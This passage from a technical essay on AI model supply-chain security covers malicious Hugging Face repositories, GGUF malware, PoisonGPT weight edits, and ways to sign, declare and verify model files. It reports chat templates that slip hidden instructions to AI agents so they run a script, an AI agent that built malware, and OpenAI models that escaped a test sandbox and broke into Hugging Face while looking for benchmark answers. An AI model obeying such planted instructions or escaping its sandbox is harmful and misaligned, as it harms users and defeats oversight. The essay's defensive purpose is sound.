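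Another campaign relied on a setting called trust_remote_code, which lets a model loader run Python code from the model's repository. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes 31 malicious repositories that the company Pluto Security found under seven accounts. They posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a Chinese open-weight model. The most popular had 28,412 downloads by 28 October 2026 and contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner.

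Hugging Face's automatic scans of that repository, which use tools from Protect AI and JFrog, missed it. According to Antipov, the scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not detect what the Python code would do. Pluto found the first wave of repositories because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. A few days after the hub removed those repositories, 19 more appeared.

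ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a similar case that JFrog itself reported on 24 November. An AI agent published a fake Llama model that stole credentials from any machine that loaded it with remote code allowed. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and so posted its operator's keys to the hub. Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights, and this one drew no warning from Hugging Face. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog knew of no real victim.

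A user can avoid these attacks by refusing to run code from the repository. The example copy is a plain GGUF file, so it shouldn't need any. But GGUF files can also hide malicious content. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub on 26 November and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total.

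Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k. A GGUF file's header specifies where the weights end, and the usual programs never read past that point. After that point, Mir2k added a Windows program for remotely controlling the victim's computer. In one file, Mir2k compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that virus scanners look for. This wouldn't work with the safetensors format, because its loader rejects files with leftover bytes.

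The program could not start by itself, so Mir2k later changed the chat template. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that Mir2k created its repositories on 22 November and that both templates were clean when the models were uploaded. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced them with templates that told the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user pasted the command into PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool, it unpacked the program and started it. An inspector who had chatted with either model on 25 November would have seen normal answers. Accepting a model should therefore mean accepting one exact file, identified by its hash, and not any later version in the repository.

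The other three models, from an account called timdedid, contained something closer to the hidden rules that concern a model inspector. When a user's message included "What is", their chat template inserted a fake system instruction, hidden from the user, for any AI agent with PowerShell access to download and run a script. This conditional rule needs no change to the weights. It is easy to find because anyone who opens the template can read both the trigger and the instruction.

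*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face has since disabled all five repositories. But removing a model from a hub doesn't remove copies elsewhere, and a copy of one timdedid model was still available from the public library of Ollama, another program for running models.

### What the scan could not see

Düzgün found five malicious repositories out of 3.27 million, about one in 650,000, by looking for suspicious templates and for bytes that didn't belong in the file. A weight edit produces neither, so this figure doesn't measure the rate of backdoors on the hub. The scanning tool can also rebuild a clean file, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so a hidden rule in the weights would remain.

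Malware in a model repository needs both a malicious program and something to start it, so a scanner can look for both. Even EvilModel, a research attack that hid malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights, needed another program to extract it. A hidden rule in the weights needs no separate program because the model's ordinary arithmetic carries it out, and the file contains only numbers of the expected type in matrices of the expected shape.

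The best-known public example of edited weights on the hub is a 2023 demonstration by the French company Mithril Security. It altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and uploaded it under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, the model behaved normally most of the time but answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first person to land on the moon.

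In *PoisonGPT*, Mithril Security describes using ROME, a published method for changing single facts in a model. ROME makes a rank-one change to one feed-forward matrix, so the edit has the same form as the small changes described earlier. The company pointed out that a model edited this way can still pass the benchmarks a hub might use to screen uploads. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril Security publicly said the model was malicious.

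Two simple checks could have exposed the fake: looking carefully for the missing letter, and comparing the file's hash with that of EleutherAI's original, since the two were supposed to be the same model. Neither check helps much with the example copy, because its publisher doesn't pretend to be the developer and its hash is expected to differ from the original's.

PoisonGPT is the only one of these model incidents in which someone changed the weights to change the model's behaviour, and its makers announced it. The others are poor evidence about whether anyone has done the same in secret, because none of the methods that exposed them would detect such an edit. Criminals may well prefer malware for now, since a cryptocurrency miner earns money as soon as it runs, whereas a hidden rule helps the attacker only if the victim uses the model for something the attacker cares about. Banks and government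 offices are more likely than hobbyists to use a model that way, so they have less reason to be reassured.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A copy can also change after an honest publisher has uploaded it, if an attacker breaks into the hub. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, though not to alter the models hosted there. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with several safeguards turned off. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the models got out of the test environment through a weakness in a package server and reached Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's assessment was that they were looking for solutions to the benchmark used in the test.

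The agents got in through the hub's processing of datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, from which the agents collected credentials and moved on to other systems. An AI-assisted monitoring system eventually flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them.

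According to noze, the agents gained write access to source code and obtained a key for signing identity tokens, which let them issue valid tokens. If a hub kept a key for signing model files in a similar place, an intruder could presumably sign altered models too. A developer's signature is safer in this respect if the developer keeps the key off the hub.

Hugging Face said only that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. It made a stronger claim about its own software, saying it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean, and noze adds that they matched the expected hashes. The known write access was to source code rather than stored models, which makes tampering with models less likely. But all this comes from the victim's own investigation, and noze still listed independent confirmation as an open question.

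Dubach argues that reports of such incidents should distinguish between access, modification and publication. The agents had permission to change some source code, even though Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that shipped. Users can check a file against a reference from outside the hub, such as a hash on the developer's website or a copy of the file downloaded before the intrusion.

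### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Once Freund suspected the XZ library, other programmers could read the build script and work out what the backdoor's hidden code did. Model weights have no such readable source. The nearest equivalent is the training data and the training program, and most publishers release neither in full. Even someone who had both could not tell from reading them how the finished model would respond to a particular phrase.

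Comparing two versions is also less informative for models than for software. A software comparison usually shows a few changed lines, and a reviewer can ask what each is for. Comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy produces billions of small numbers. Even when a repair changes only a few columns, the numbers aren't labeled with their purpose.

Software developers have had considerable success in making builds repeatable down to the last bit, but a model trained twice on the same data may come out with different weights, so a mismatch doesn't show that anyone cheated. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the order of the steps can affect the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to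 101. Training involves an enormous number of such sums, which the hardware may carry out in a different order each time, and small differences can grow as training continues.

Compression is more like building ordinary software. It applies a fixed set of calculations to one file and writes another, so an independent rebuild is a realistic goal. The same is true of a declared edit if the exact numbers are available, as they are for Astra's repair.

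Losing the chance of a lucky discovery may matter most in practice. The XZ backdoor slowed down logins because it gave the computer extra work. Changing the numbers in a weight matrix adds no work, since the program multiplies the same number of entries as before, and it produces no warning message or connection to a strange address. A hidden rule can still leak, as Mendoza-Smith's did, but the user would see an odd answer, and people are used to odd answers from language models.

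In nearly every incident, comparing the file with something the attacker did not control would have detected the attack. Reading the chat template or script would have been enough to find the hidden instructions.

| Incident | Where the change entered | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | A package added by a new maintainer | Comparing the added package with its public source |
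| SolarWinds, 2020 | The company's build machine | Rebuilding from the same source on a separate machine |
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | An edited copy under a look-alike name | Comparing the file's hash with the developer's original |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | A build script in the release archive, with code hidden in test files | Comparing the archive with the public repository and explaining every difference |
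| TanStack, May 2026 | A cache that the release process reused | Rebuilding from clean inputs without that cache |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | A script in a look-alike repository | Checking the account name, or reading the script |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | The hub's processing of datasets; no known change to a model | For any altered model file, a hash kept outside the hub |
| Fake Qwen2 models, autumn 2026 | Python code in the repository | Reading the code before allowing it to run |
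| JFrog's case, November 2026 | Python code and unsafe model files | Refusing remote code and unsafe file formats |
| Mir2k, November 2026 | Bytes after the weights, then a new chat template | Checking where the file should end, and reading the template again after each update |
| timdedid, November 2026 | The chat template | Reading the template, or comparing it with the base model's |

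## Checking that the files are the ones the publisher released

The simplest thing to compare a downloaded model with is the publisher's own signed list of files. If the two agree, no hub, mirror or intruder changed the files after the publisher signed them. An inspector would go through these steps:

1. Find out who should have signed the model, from a source other than the site that hosts it.
2. Download one fixed version of the files, along with the signature.
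3. Check that the signature is valid and that it belongs to the expected signer.
4. If the publisher used a public log, check that the log contains the signature.
5. Hash every downloaded file and compare the results with the signed list.
6. Reject the release if a hash differs, a listed file is missing, or the folder contains a file that is not on the list.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends that users decide whether they trust the signer before they check the signature. Most of the protection comes from that decision, because anyone can make a valid signature.

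IBM's *Signature verification*, a page on the company's own site, gives the email address and login service behind a genuine signature on a Granite model. An intruder on Hugging Face could not change that page. Users who follow NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* download the company's certificate from the same catalogue service that supplies the models. An intruder who controlled that service could presumably replace both the certificate and the models, so a copy of the certificate saved earlier is safer.

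A small publisher may have no website to consult. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of package registries, mentions a fallback called trust on first use, in which the inspector records who signed the first version and objects if someone else signs a later one. If event-stream's author had signed its releases, this rule would have flagged the new maintainer. The rule doesn't help if the first version was already bad.

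### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

A model is usually a folder of files that have to work together. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a signature format for such folders. One signature covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer as a unit (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

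The signing program first hashes every file and writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash. It puts the manifest into a standard statement and signs the statement. Then it packs the statement, the signature and the material for verifying the signature (a public key, a certificate or proof of a log entry) into one small file. The signature is detached, meaning it is stored alongside the model and leaves the model's files unchanged. An inspector should not rely on a public key packed with the signature, since an attacker could supply their own key.

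The checking program verifies the signature on the manifest, then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with a Granite model. The check passes at first, but fails after the user deletes config.json, a small settings file.

Signing the folder as a whole also stops an attacker from mixing files from different releases. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an old chat template that had a known fault, and every signature would still be valid.

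### Keys, certificates and short-lived identities

OMS works with several kinds of key, and the publisher's choice determines what the inspector has to know beforehand.

If the publisher signs the files with a bare key, the inspector needs an authentic copy of the matching public key. The inspector can then check signatures offline, but the publisher has to guard the secret key for years, and anyone who steals a copy can sign anything as the publisher. With a certificate, an authority vouches that the key belongs to the named publisher, so the inspector can trust one authority instead of collecting a key from each publisher. A self-signed certificate is little better than a bare key because no separate authority vouches for it.

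Sigstore is a public service for signing software, and its *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a publisher can sign a model without having to keep a key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate that ties a key to that account. The publisher signs the model, and the signature and certificate go into a public log. The log entry's timestamp lets people confirm years later that the certificate was valid when the model was signed. An automated build process can also log in, in which case the certificate ties the key to the address of the build script.

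Publishers can log in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, so practically anyone can get a Sigstore certificate. The checking program therefore has no default signer. Red Hat's *Model Transparency* shows that the user has to enter the expected account and login service.

### What a public log adds

A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot secretly change old ones. Such logs usually store their entries in a tree of hashes. If the entries are A, B, C and D, the log hashes A with B and C with D, then hashes the two results to get a single root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B, and the inspector recomputes the root. A log with a billion entries needs only about 30 hashes per proof. Changing an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had kept earlier roots could detect it.

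Sigstore's log doesn't stop a publisher from giving different users different versions of a model, although Google claims it does and recommends Sigstore partly because of the log. A dishonest publisher could sign a clean version of the example copy for the public and a backdoored version for one bank. Both signatures would be in the log, and the bank's check would pass. The bank's software would reject a signature that is missing from the log, so the publisher can't keep the second signature secret, but somebody still has to notice the entry and ask about it.

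Publishers who watch the log for their own name can find out if a thief or a rogue employee has signed something as them. Red Hat's page recommends doing this and mentions that Sigstore is developing a monitoring program. A dishonest publisher won't report itself, so customers or an outside auditor would have to watch the log instead. This would be hard because they would see hashes, not models, and honest publishers also sign new versions all the time. The log also wouldn't show where each version went. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out, a file has the same Sigstore signature whichever registry distributes it.

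### Files besides the weights

A signature protects only the files on its list. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested an attack on fifteen deployed models that alters only the code around the model and a settings file. It can change what the user sees while the weights stay the same, so a check on the weights alone would pass. Each of the following can change a model's behaviour or harm its user in a similar way:

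| Part of the release | What an attacker could do if the signature left it out |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Change the model's settings, or direct the loader to new Python code |
| Tokenizer | Swap the entries for two words, so that the model reads one as the other |
| Chat template | Insert a hidden instruction when a message contains a certain phrase, as in timdedid's models |
| Custom code | Apply a conditional steering rule while the model runs |
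| Adapter | Add a rule on top of the genuine weights |
| Steering file | Replace a harmless steering vector with one that weakens refusals |
| Bytes after the last tensor | Store a malicious program, as Mir2k did |

The standard OMS program covers all of these by default if they are in the folder. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, it hashes whole files, including any bytes after the last tensor, and skips only Git's own files. But a publisher can exclude more files, and the documentation's example excludes README.md, which is the model card on Hugging Face. An inspector should therefore check which files the signature covers as well as whether verification succeeded.

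The same documentation mentions hashing individual tensors as a possible way to save time in future. For GGUF files, the hashes would then no longer cover the tokenizer and chat template, which are in the header, unless the header had its own hash.

The signature also can't cover anything outside the folder, such as a control vector that the user's start command loads from elsewhere.

### Who signs, and who checks

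NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing models. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, including models that others trained, and the catalogue marks them with a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA's instructions use Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as an example. The signature on that model shows that NVIDIA published the files, but doesn't by itself show that they are the files Meta released.

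Elsewhere, signing is still at the trial stage. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's model hub, Kaggle, that automatically signs each model at upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity. In April 2025, Google described version 1.0 of the signing program as stable, but the package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, labels it "alpha".

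Hugging Face lets publishers sign their commits (the recorded changes to a repository). In the most recent count, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Claimed or Attested* (2026) found that 17.59% of 5.87 billion public git commits were signed, but the ratio between the two figures means little because one counts repositories and the other counts commits. The Hugging Face figure is also old and does not cover OMS signatures, though I would still be surprised if signing were common there today.

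Even a signed commit on Hugging Face was hard for outsiders to check. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) notes that the hub did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the hub's own "verified" mark. An intruder with enough control over the hub could fake that mark.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking the signature every time someone uploads a model, deploys it or builds another model from it. Common tools do much less. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes a command that compares downloaded files with the hub's checksums. Users have to run it themselves, and missing or extra files produce only a warning by default. The command would also accept a file that an intruder had replaced on the hub, because the checksum would come from the hub too. NIM, NVIDIA's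 software for running models, compares checksums automatically but leaves users to check the signature.

The situation is similar on company servers. Kliukovkin's *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026) states that checking signatures at this stage "remains manual". KServe, a widely used program for serving models, downloads weights from a hub or storage service and starts them without verifying anything. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that verifies signatures, but only for workloads an administrator has labelled.

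Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe and measured how much time the hashing would add. Hashing a 140-gigabyte model during the download changed the total time by less than 0.1%, while reading the files again afterwards added 53%. Speed is therefore not a good reason to skip the check, as long as the hashing is done during the download.

### How the check fails

An attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. Kliukovkin therefore argues that a missing signature must stop a model from loading, as an invalid one does. On a hub where hardly anyone signs, this rule would exclude nearly every model. An inspector who accepts an unsigned copy can at least record its hash and reject any later copy whose hash differs.

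The attacker can also offer an older version that the publisher signed and later withdrew because of a fault, or a different model by the same publisher. Both have genuine signatures, so the inspector has to specify the model's name and version in advance, or preferably the exact hash.

Signatures don't stop look-alike names from fooling users. The owner of the fake "EleuterAI" account could have signed the altered model under that spelling, and the check would have succeeded for a user who copied the expected name from the repository page. A stolen account is worse, because the name is then correct. With Sigstore, whoever controls the publisher's login can sign, and a hub that signs uploads automatically would sign the thief's files too. The 2023 study of Hugging Face also found that any member of an organisation with write access can change any of its models, so an attacker needs only one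 such member's account.

All these failures involve someone other than the publisher, but a model can also be altered before the publisher signs it. Suppose the example copy's publisher signs the whole folder through Sigstore and gives the expected identity on a personal website, and the inspector finds nothing wrong in any of the six steps. This proves that the publisher released exactly these files, but a copy with a hidden rule added before signing would also have passed. The signature also doesn't connect the copy to the original developer's weights.

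A signed manifest does give the inspector someone to hold responsible. If the manifest includes the model card, the publisher has signed the statement that the copy contains one added rule, and cannot reword it later without invalidating the signature. The Coalition for Secure AI expects users to stop trusting a signer whose claim turns out to be false. Losing that trust would hurt a company like IBM more than an anonymous publisher, who can open a new account in minutes.

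## Declaring an edit so that others can check it

Even if the example copy's publisher signs a claim that the copy contains one added rule, nobody can check the claim against the file, because it doesn't specify the exact base model, which matrices were changed or by how much. The software industry already has machine-readable formats for declaring what a product contains, and recent versions cover AI models.

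### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, asks for each component's name, version, producer, licence, hash and dependencies in its *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with partners in 13 other countries. These lists are mostly useful after somebody finds a flaw. When Freund exposed the XZ backdoor, a company with complete SBOMs could have searched them for the affected versions. A list of a model's parent models would help in the same way if one of them turned out to contain a backdoor.

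An author who leaves a field empty should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. The author should also sign the SBOM, but CISA treats accuracy and completeness as separate matters, outside the scope of its guidance. CISA suggests analysing the finished program to find components missing from the SBOM.

CISA added no fields for AI. It refers readers to guidance that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May, following an outline in June 2025. The guidance is voluntary. Its fields for each model include a hash of the weights, the training methods and the "lineage", such as the model it was fine-tuned from.

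Publishers usually write SBOMs in one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. CycloneDX began at OWASP, a software-security foundation, and the standards body Ecma adopted version 1.7 in December 2025. The Linux Foundation maintains SPDX.

### Can these formats describe a steering edit?

Suppose a publisher wants to declare that it stored a steering vector in layers 14 to 18. These are the fields where the information could go:

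| Format | Field | What the publisher could enter |
|---|---|---|
| CycloneDX | Ancestors | The base model, but not the edit |
| CycloneDX | Patches | A link to a file with the changed numbers |
| CycloneDX | Tuning method | A label; the guide's examples are "sft" and "rlhf", two kinds of fine-tuning |
| CycloneDX | Formulation | The edit as a task, with inputs, outputs and steps in the publisher's own words |
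| SPDX | Information about training | The whole sentence, as free text |
| SPDX | Hyperparameter | Pairs with made-up names, such as "steering layers: 14–18" |
| SPDX | Build profile | The settings and environment of the program that made the edit |
| G7 list | Description and training properties | The whole sentence, or a link to it |
| G7 list | Model hash | The hash of the finished file, which doesn't show what changed |

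A publisher could therefore make the declaration in either format, but only in its own words or with its own field names. Someone searching many SBOMs for steered models would have to guess which terms each publisher had used. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* recommends recording fine-tuning, quantization, format conversion, pruning and adapters in a model's pedigree, but does not list steering. SPDX version 3.0.1 has nine profiles, of which only the core profile is mandatory, so publishers can easily leave out the AI fields altogether (SPDX, 2024).

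CycloneDX comes closest, because its patches and formulation fields together could describe both the change and how the publisher made it. According to OWASP CycloneDX, the format has been able to record the patches that make a modified version of a component unique since 2019. These patches were meant for source code, so existing tools probably couldn't apply one to a weight matrix.

Even the standard fields can be too imprecise for an inspector. In the OWASP guide's example of a fine-tuned model, the entry for the base model gives only a name, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, with no version or hash. Another example records a chat template only by its name, ChatML, so an altered template with a hidden instruction could have the same entry. The guide also gives a model's score on the MMLU benchmark as 58.2, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. The interval doesn't contain the score,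 and nothing in the format prevents this error. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) states that the standard has no mechanism for verifying that an SBOM is accurate or complete.

### A draft for signed records

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records for a model's training data, weights, quantization and deployment, and for each answer the model gives. Each record refers to an earlier one, so a checker can follow the chain back to the training data. The proposal is an individual draft, not a standard, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one has an expiry date of 2 October 2026.

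The draft has no record for fine-tuning, merging or editing. The example copy's publisher could sign a record of the edited weights, but that record has no field for a base model. The closest fit is the quantization record, which lists each layer's hash before and after compression, the largest error that compression introduced, and the mean squared error. Sharif suggests that unusually high errors in a layer may indicate tampering.

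A small edit would barely change the mean squared error. In an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, one column is 1/14,336 of the last matrix in a feed-forward block. If an editor changes every number in that column by ten times the typical rounding error, the mean squared error rises by about 100/14,336, or 0.7%. The largest error is more sensitive to such an edit, but a single block of weights that happens to round badly can also raise it. Liu and Tsai found that a targeted edit could evade their own statistical test for tampering, and they warn that the draft's error limits have the same weakness.

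Someone also has to recompute the errors, because the publisher supplies them. The draft's example gives a largest error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003. These can't both be right, because the mean squared error can't exceed the square of the largest error, which is 0.00000144. The numbers are presumably placeholders, but a checking program that only verified the signature would accept them.

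### What an edit declaration should contain

A declaration is checkable if a stranger could use it to repeat the edit. The table below shows such a declaration for the example copy, with made-up values. In this example, the publisher stored the rule by replacing one feed-forward neuron in each of five layers.

| Field | Illustrative entry | How someone else could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Hash of the developer's 16-bit release: 9c41… | Recompute |
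| Method and tool | Refusal vector from contrasting prompts; edit program 0.3.1, hash 77ab… | Recompute, by running the program |
| Matrices changed | One neuron in each of layers 14 to 18 (15 matrices, 61,440 numbers) | Recompute |
| Update | 123-kilobyte file with the new numbers, hash e05d… | Recompute |
| Condition and threshold | Match with a legal-advice vector; half strength at a score of 0.3 | Recompute the vector; test the strength |
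| Prompt data and seed | 700 legal and 3,500 other prompts, hash 51fe…; seed 42 | Recompute the vectors, approximately |
| Intended effect | Refuse requests for legal advice and leave other requests alone | Test |
| Refusals, legal prompts | Base model 11 of 500; copy 431 of 500 | Test |
| Refusals, other prompts | Base model 6 of 500; copy 9 of 500 | Test |
| Edited model | Hash before compression b2c8…; hash of the 4-bit file d417… | Recompute the first; rebuild for the second |
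| Other edits | None | Rebuild |
| Reason for the edit | The publisher's insurer requires it | Trust |

The update is the most important part of the declaration, because anyone can put its 61,440 numbers into the developer's release and hash the result. If the hash matches the declared one, the update accounts for every change made before compression. A list of the changed positions would not be enough, because Mendoza-Smith fitted a second behaviour into the same positions as an honest repair. The publisher should declare the hash of the model before compression, because rounding obscures the edit in the 4-bit file.

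The prompts and the random seed let someone recalculate the vectors and confirm that the condition came from legal questions. The result will probably differ slightly on other hardware, so the comparison needs some tolerance. If an inspector accepts any vector whose cosine similarity to the recalculated one is at least 0.99, an accepted vector can have a perpendicular component 14% as long as the whole vector, because $\sqrt{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 0.14$. Raising the minimum to 0.9999 reduces this to 1.4%.

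A rule in the weights has no single threshold to read. The publisher therefore has to measure where the rule takes effect, and an inspector has to run the model to confirm the measurement.

The test results need four figures: the refusal rates of the base model and the edited copy, each on legal prompts and on other prompts. The base model's rates are needed for comparison because a high refusal rate on legal prompts might come from the developer's own training. The rates on other prompts show whether the copy refuses everything. CycloneDX can store these results fairly well because the publisher can label each score with the part of the test it applies to. In SPDX, a score is a name and a value, so the publisher would have to put the condition into the name.

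A stranger can rerun the tests but can't confirm that the rule leaves all other requests alone. The statement "Other edits: none" can also be only partly checked. Someone who rebuilds the model exactly can confirm that the publisher listed every changed number, but can't tell from the rebuild what the numbers do, so one of them could serve a purpose that the publisher left out.

### Signing each step

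A declaration also has to be tied to particular files. in-toto, a framework for recording how people produce software, does this with signed statements, each of which identifies one or more files by hash and contains a claim about them. The claim can be a build record, a set of test results or a whole CycloneDX or SPDX document. OpenSSF Model Signing already puts its list of files into an in-toto statement, so a publisher who uses it could sign an edit declaration in much the same way.

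The example copy would need three statements:

1. Conversion: the developer's release goes in, and a 16-bit GGUF file comes out.
2. Edit: that file and the update go in, and an edited 16-bit file comes out.
3. Compression: the edited file and any calibration statistics go in, and the 4-bit file comes out.

With in-toto, a project's owner can also sign a plan listing the steps and who may sign each one. A checking program then confirms that the right people signed and that the output of each step is the input of the next. If someone altered the file between two steps, the hashes would no longer match. But a publisher could still hide an edit within a step. For example, the publisher could declare the proper 16-bit file as the input to compression, compress a backdoored one instead, and sign the statement. Every hash would match, and only someone who repeated the compression would notice.

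SLSA's build levels describe how hard it is to make a false statement like this. At Level 1, a build record exists, but the publisher may have written anything in it. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key out of reach of the publisher's build steps. Most people who edit models probably do it on their own computer or a rented one, so their records would reach Level 1 at most. A higher level is no guarantee, since TanStack's malicious packages had Level 3 records. Anyone can repeat a stored edit if the publisher releases the update, so a successful rebuild is better evidence than a higher level.

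### How much to disclose

Publishers have some good reasons to keep parts of a declaration private. A person who knows the condition vector and the threshold can score different wordings of a request and pick one that doesn't trigger the rule. That hardly matters for a rule about legal advice, but it would matter for a rule against helping people make weapons. The declared prompts may also come from customers, and a company that spent months finding a good vector may not want to give it to competitors.

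Secrecy protects an open-weight model much less than a hosted one. Anyone can download the copy and its base model and compare them, and a determined person could find or undo much of the edit without a declaration. People can also try thousands of wordings on their own hardware without the publisher seeing. Keeping the condition secret would therefore mostly hinder honest users who want to check the copy. The weights reveal much less about how the publisher found the vector, so it makes more sense to keep the prompts used to find it secret than the update.

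Existing formats let a publisher limit what it discloses. According to Ecma International, a publisher can describe how it made a component in a separate CycloneDX document with its own access controls. CISA allows authors to withhold information if they say so, and asks them to let recipients enquire about any security-related omissions. But recipients may treat an SBOM as incomplete if essential data is missing.

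A publisher can also commit to a secret by publishing its hash. An auditor who later receives the secret can hash it and confirm that the publisher hasn't changed it. If the secret is short, others could find it by hashing every possible value, so the publisher has to add a long random number before hashing. The layer, threshold and side of the threshold in a rule like Lee and colleagues' have only 64,064 combinations, assuming 32 layers and 1,001 thresholds between 0 and 1. A laptop could hash all of them in less than a second.

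A publisher could declare the prompts with the method that Sharif proposes for training data. The publisher puts them in a hash tree, like the one in a transparency log, and can then prove that any single prompt is in the set without revealing the others. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 prompts helped to build a hidden rule. An auditor who asked to see 100 prompts at random would have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of those. A dishonest publisher would try to leave them out of the tree, but then the published vector would not match the one the auditor recalculated from all the prompts in the tree.

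A matching hash doesn't prove that the publisher used the secret to make the copy. The auditor has to rebuild the copy using the secret and sign a statement about the result, and users then have to trust the auditor. CycloneDX has fields for such claims and evidence, and for counter-claims.

### Comparing the declaration with the file

A backdoored version of the example copy could come with exactly the same declaration, apart from the hash of the 4-bit file. Every entry could be true except "Other edits: none". A declaration contains only what its author chose to list, so an inspector has to compare the declared change with the actual one:

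$$R = W_{\text{copy}} - W_{\text{base}} - \Delta W_{\text{declared}}$$

If the declaration is complete, the remainder $R$ should consist only of rounding errors. Suppose three weights in the base model are (0.50, −0.20, 0.10), the declared change is (0, 0.30, 0) and the copy's weights are (0.52, 0.09, 0.31). The remainder is (0.02, −0.01, 0.21). If rounding can move a weight by at most 0.03, rounding explains the first two values in the remainder but not the third.

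An honest declaration makes this comparison much easier, because the inspector can subtract the legal-advice rule instead of guessing which traces belong to it. But the subtraction works only with the right base model. If the publisher names the wrong one, by mistake or on purpose, the remainder will be full of differences unrelated to any edit.

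## Finding out which base model a copy came from

Subtracting the wrong base model from a copy can leave a difference larger than the weights. If two weight matrices have the same length (the square root of the sum of their squared entries) and cosine similarity $c$, their difference is $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ times as long as either of them. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B with its true parent and got a cosine of 0.998, so the difference is about 6% as long as the weights, and rounding accounts for it. Against an unrelated model of the same shape, the cosine was 0.003, so the difference is 141% as long as the weights and would hide a small edit.

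An inspector could try to work without the base model. Zhong and Raghunathan, who look for backdoors in the difference between the copy's weights and the base model's, also applied their method to the copy's weights alone. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

The inspector needs the exact model that the copy was made from, not a close relative. Developers often release a pretrained model and a chat model that they trained from it. If the inspector subtracts the pretrained model from a copy of the chat model, the result contains all of the developer's chat training. Many similarity scores barely distinguish the two models. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with its chat version, Instruct, and four scores were between 0.997 and 0.999. Their own score, which measures how far the main directions of each matrix have rotated,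 was 0.814. But quantization also affects this score, so a low value for a 4-bit copy might only reflect the rounding.

### Missing and mistaken parents

The first place to check is the publisher's own record of the base model, but most publishers leave it blank. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025, of which 568,496 (29.6%) named a base model. Some of the others have none to name because their developers trained them from scratch. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) had similarly reported that fewer than 30% of models named a base model. It also reported that over 60% had no documentation at all, a figure commonly misquoted as the share that document no base model.

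Even when a publisher names a parent model, it can be the wrong one. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can happen without bad intent, for example when a third party re-uploads a model. The named parent therefore still needs to be checked against the weights.

### Matching a copy to its parent

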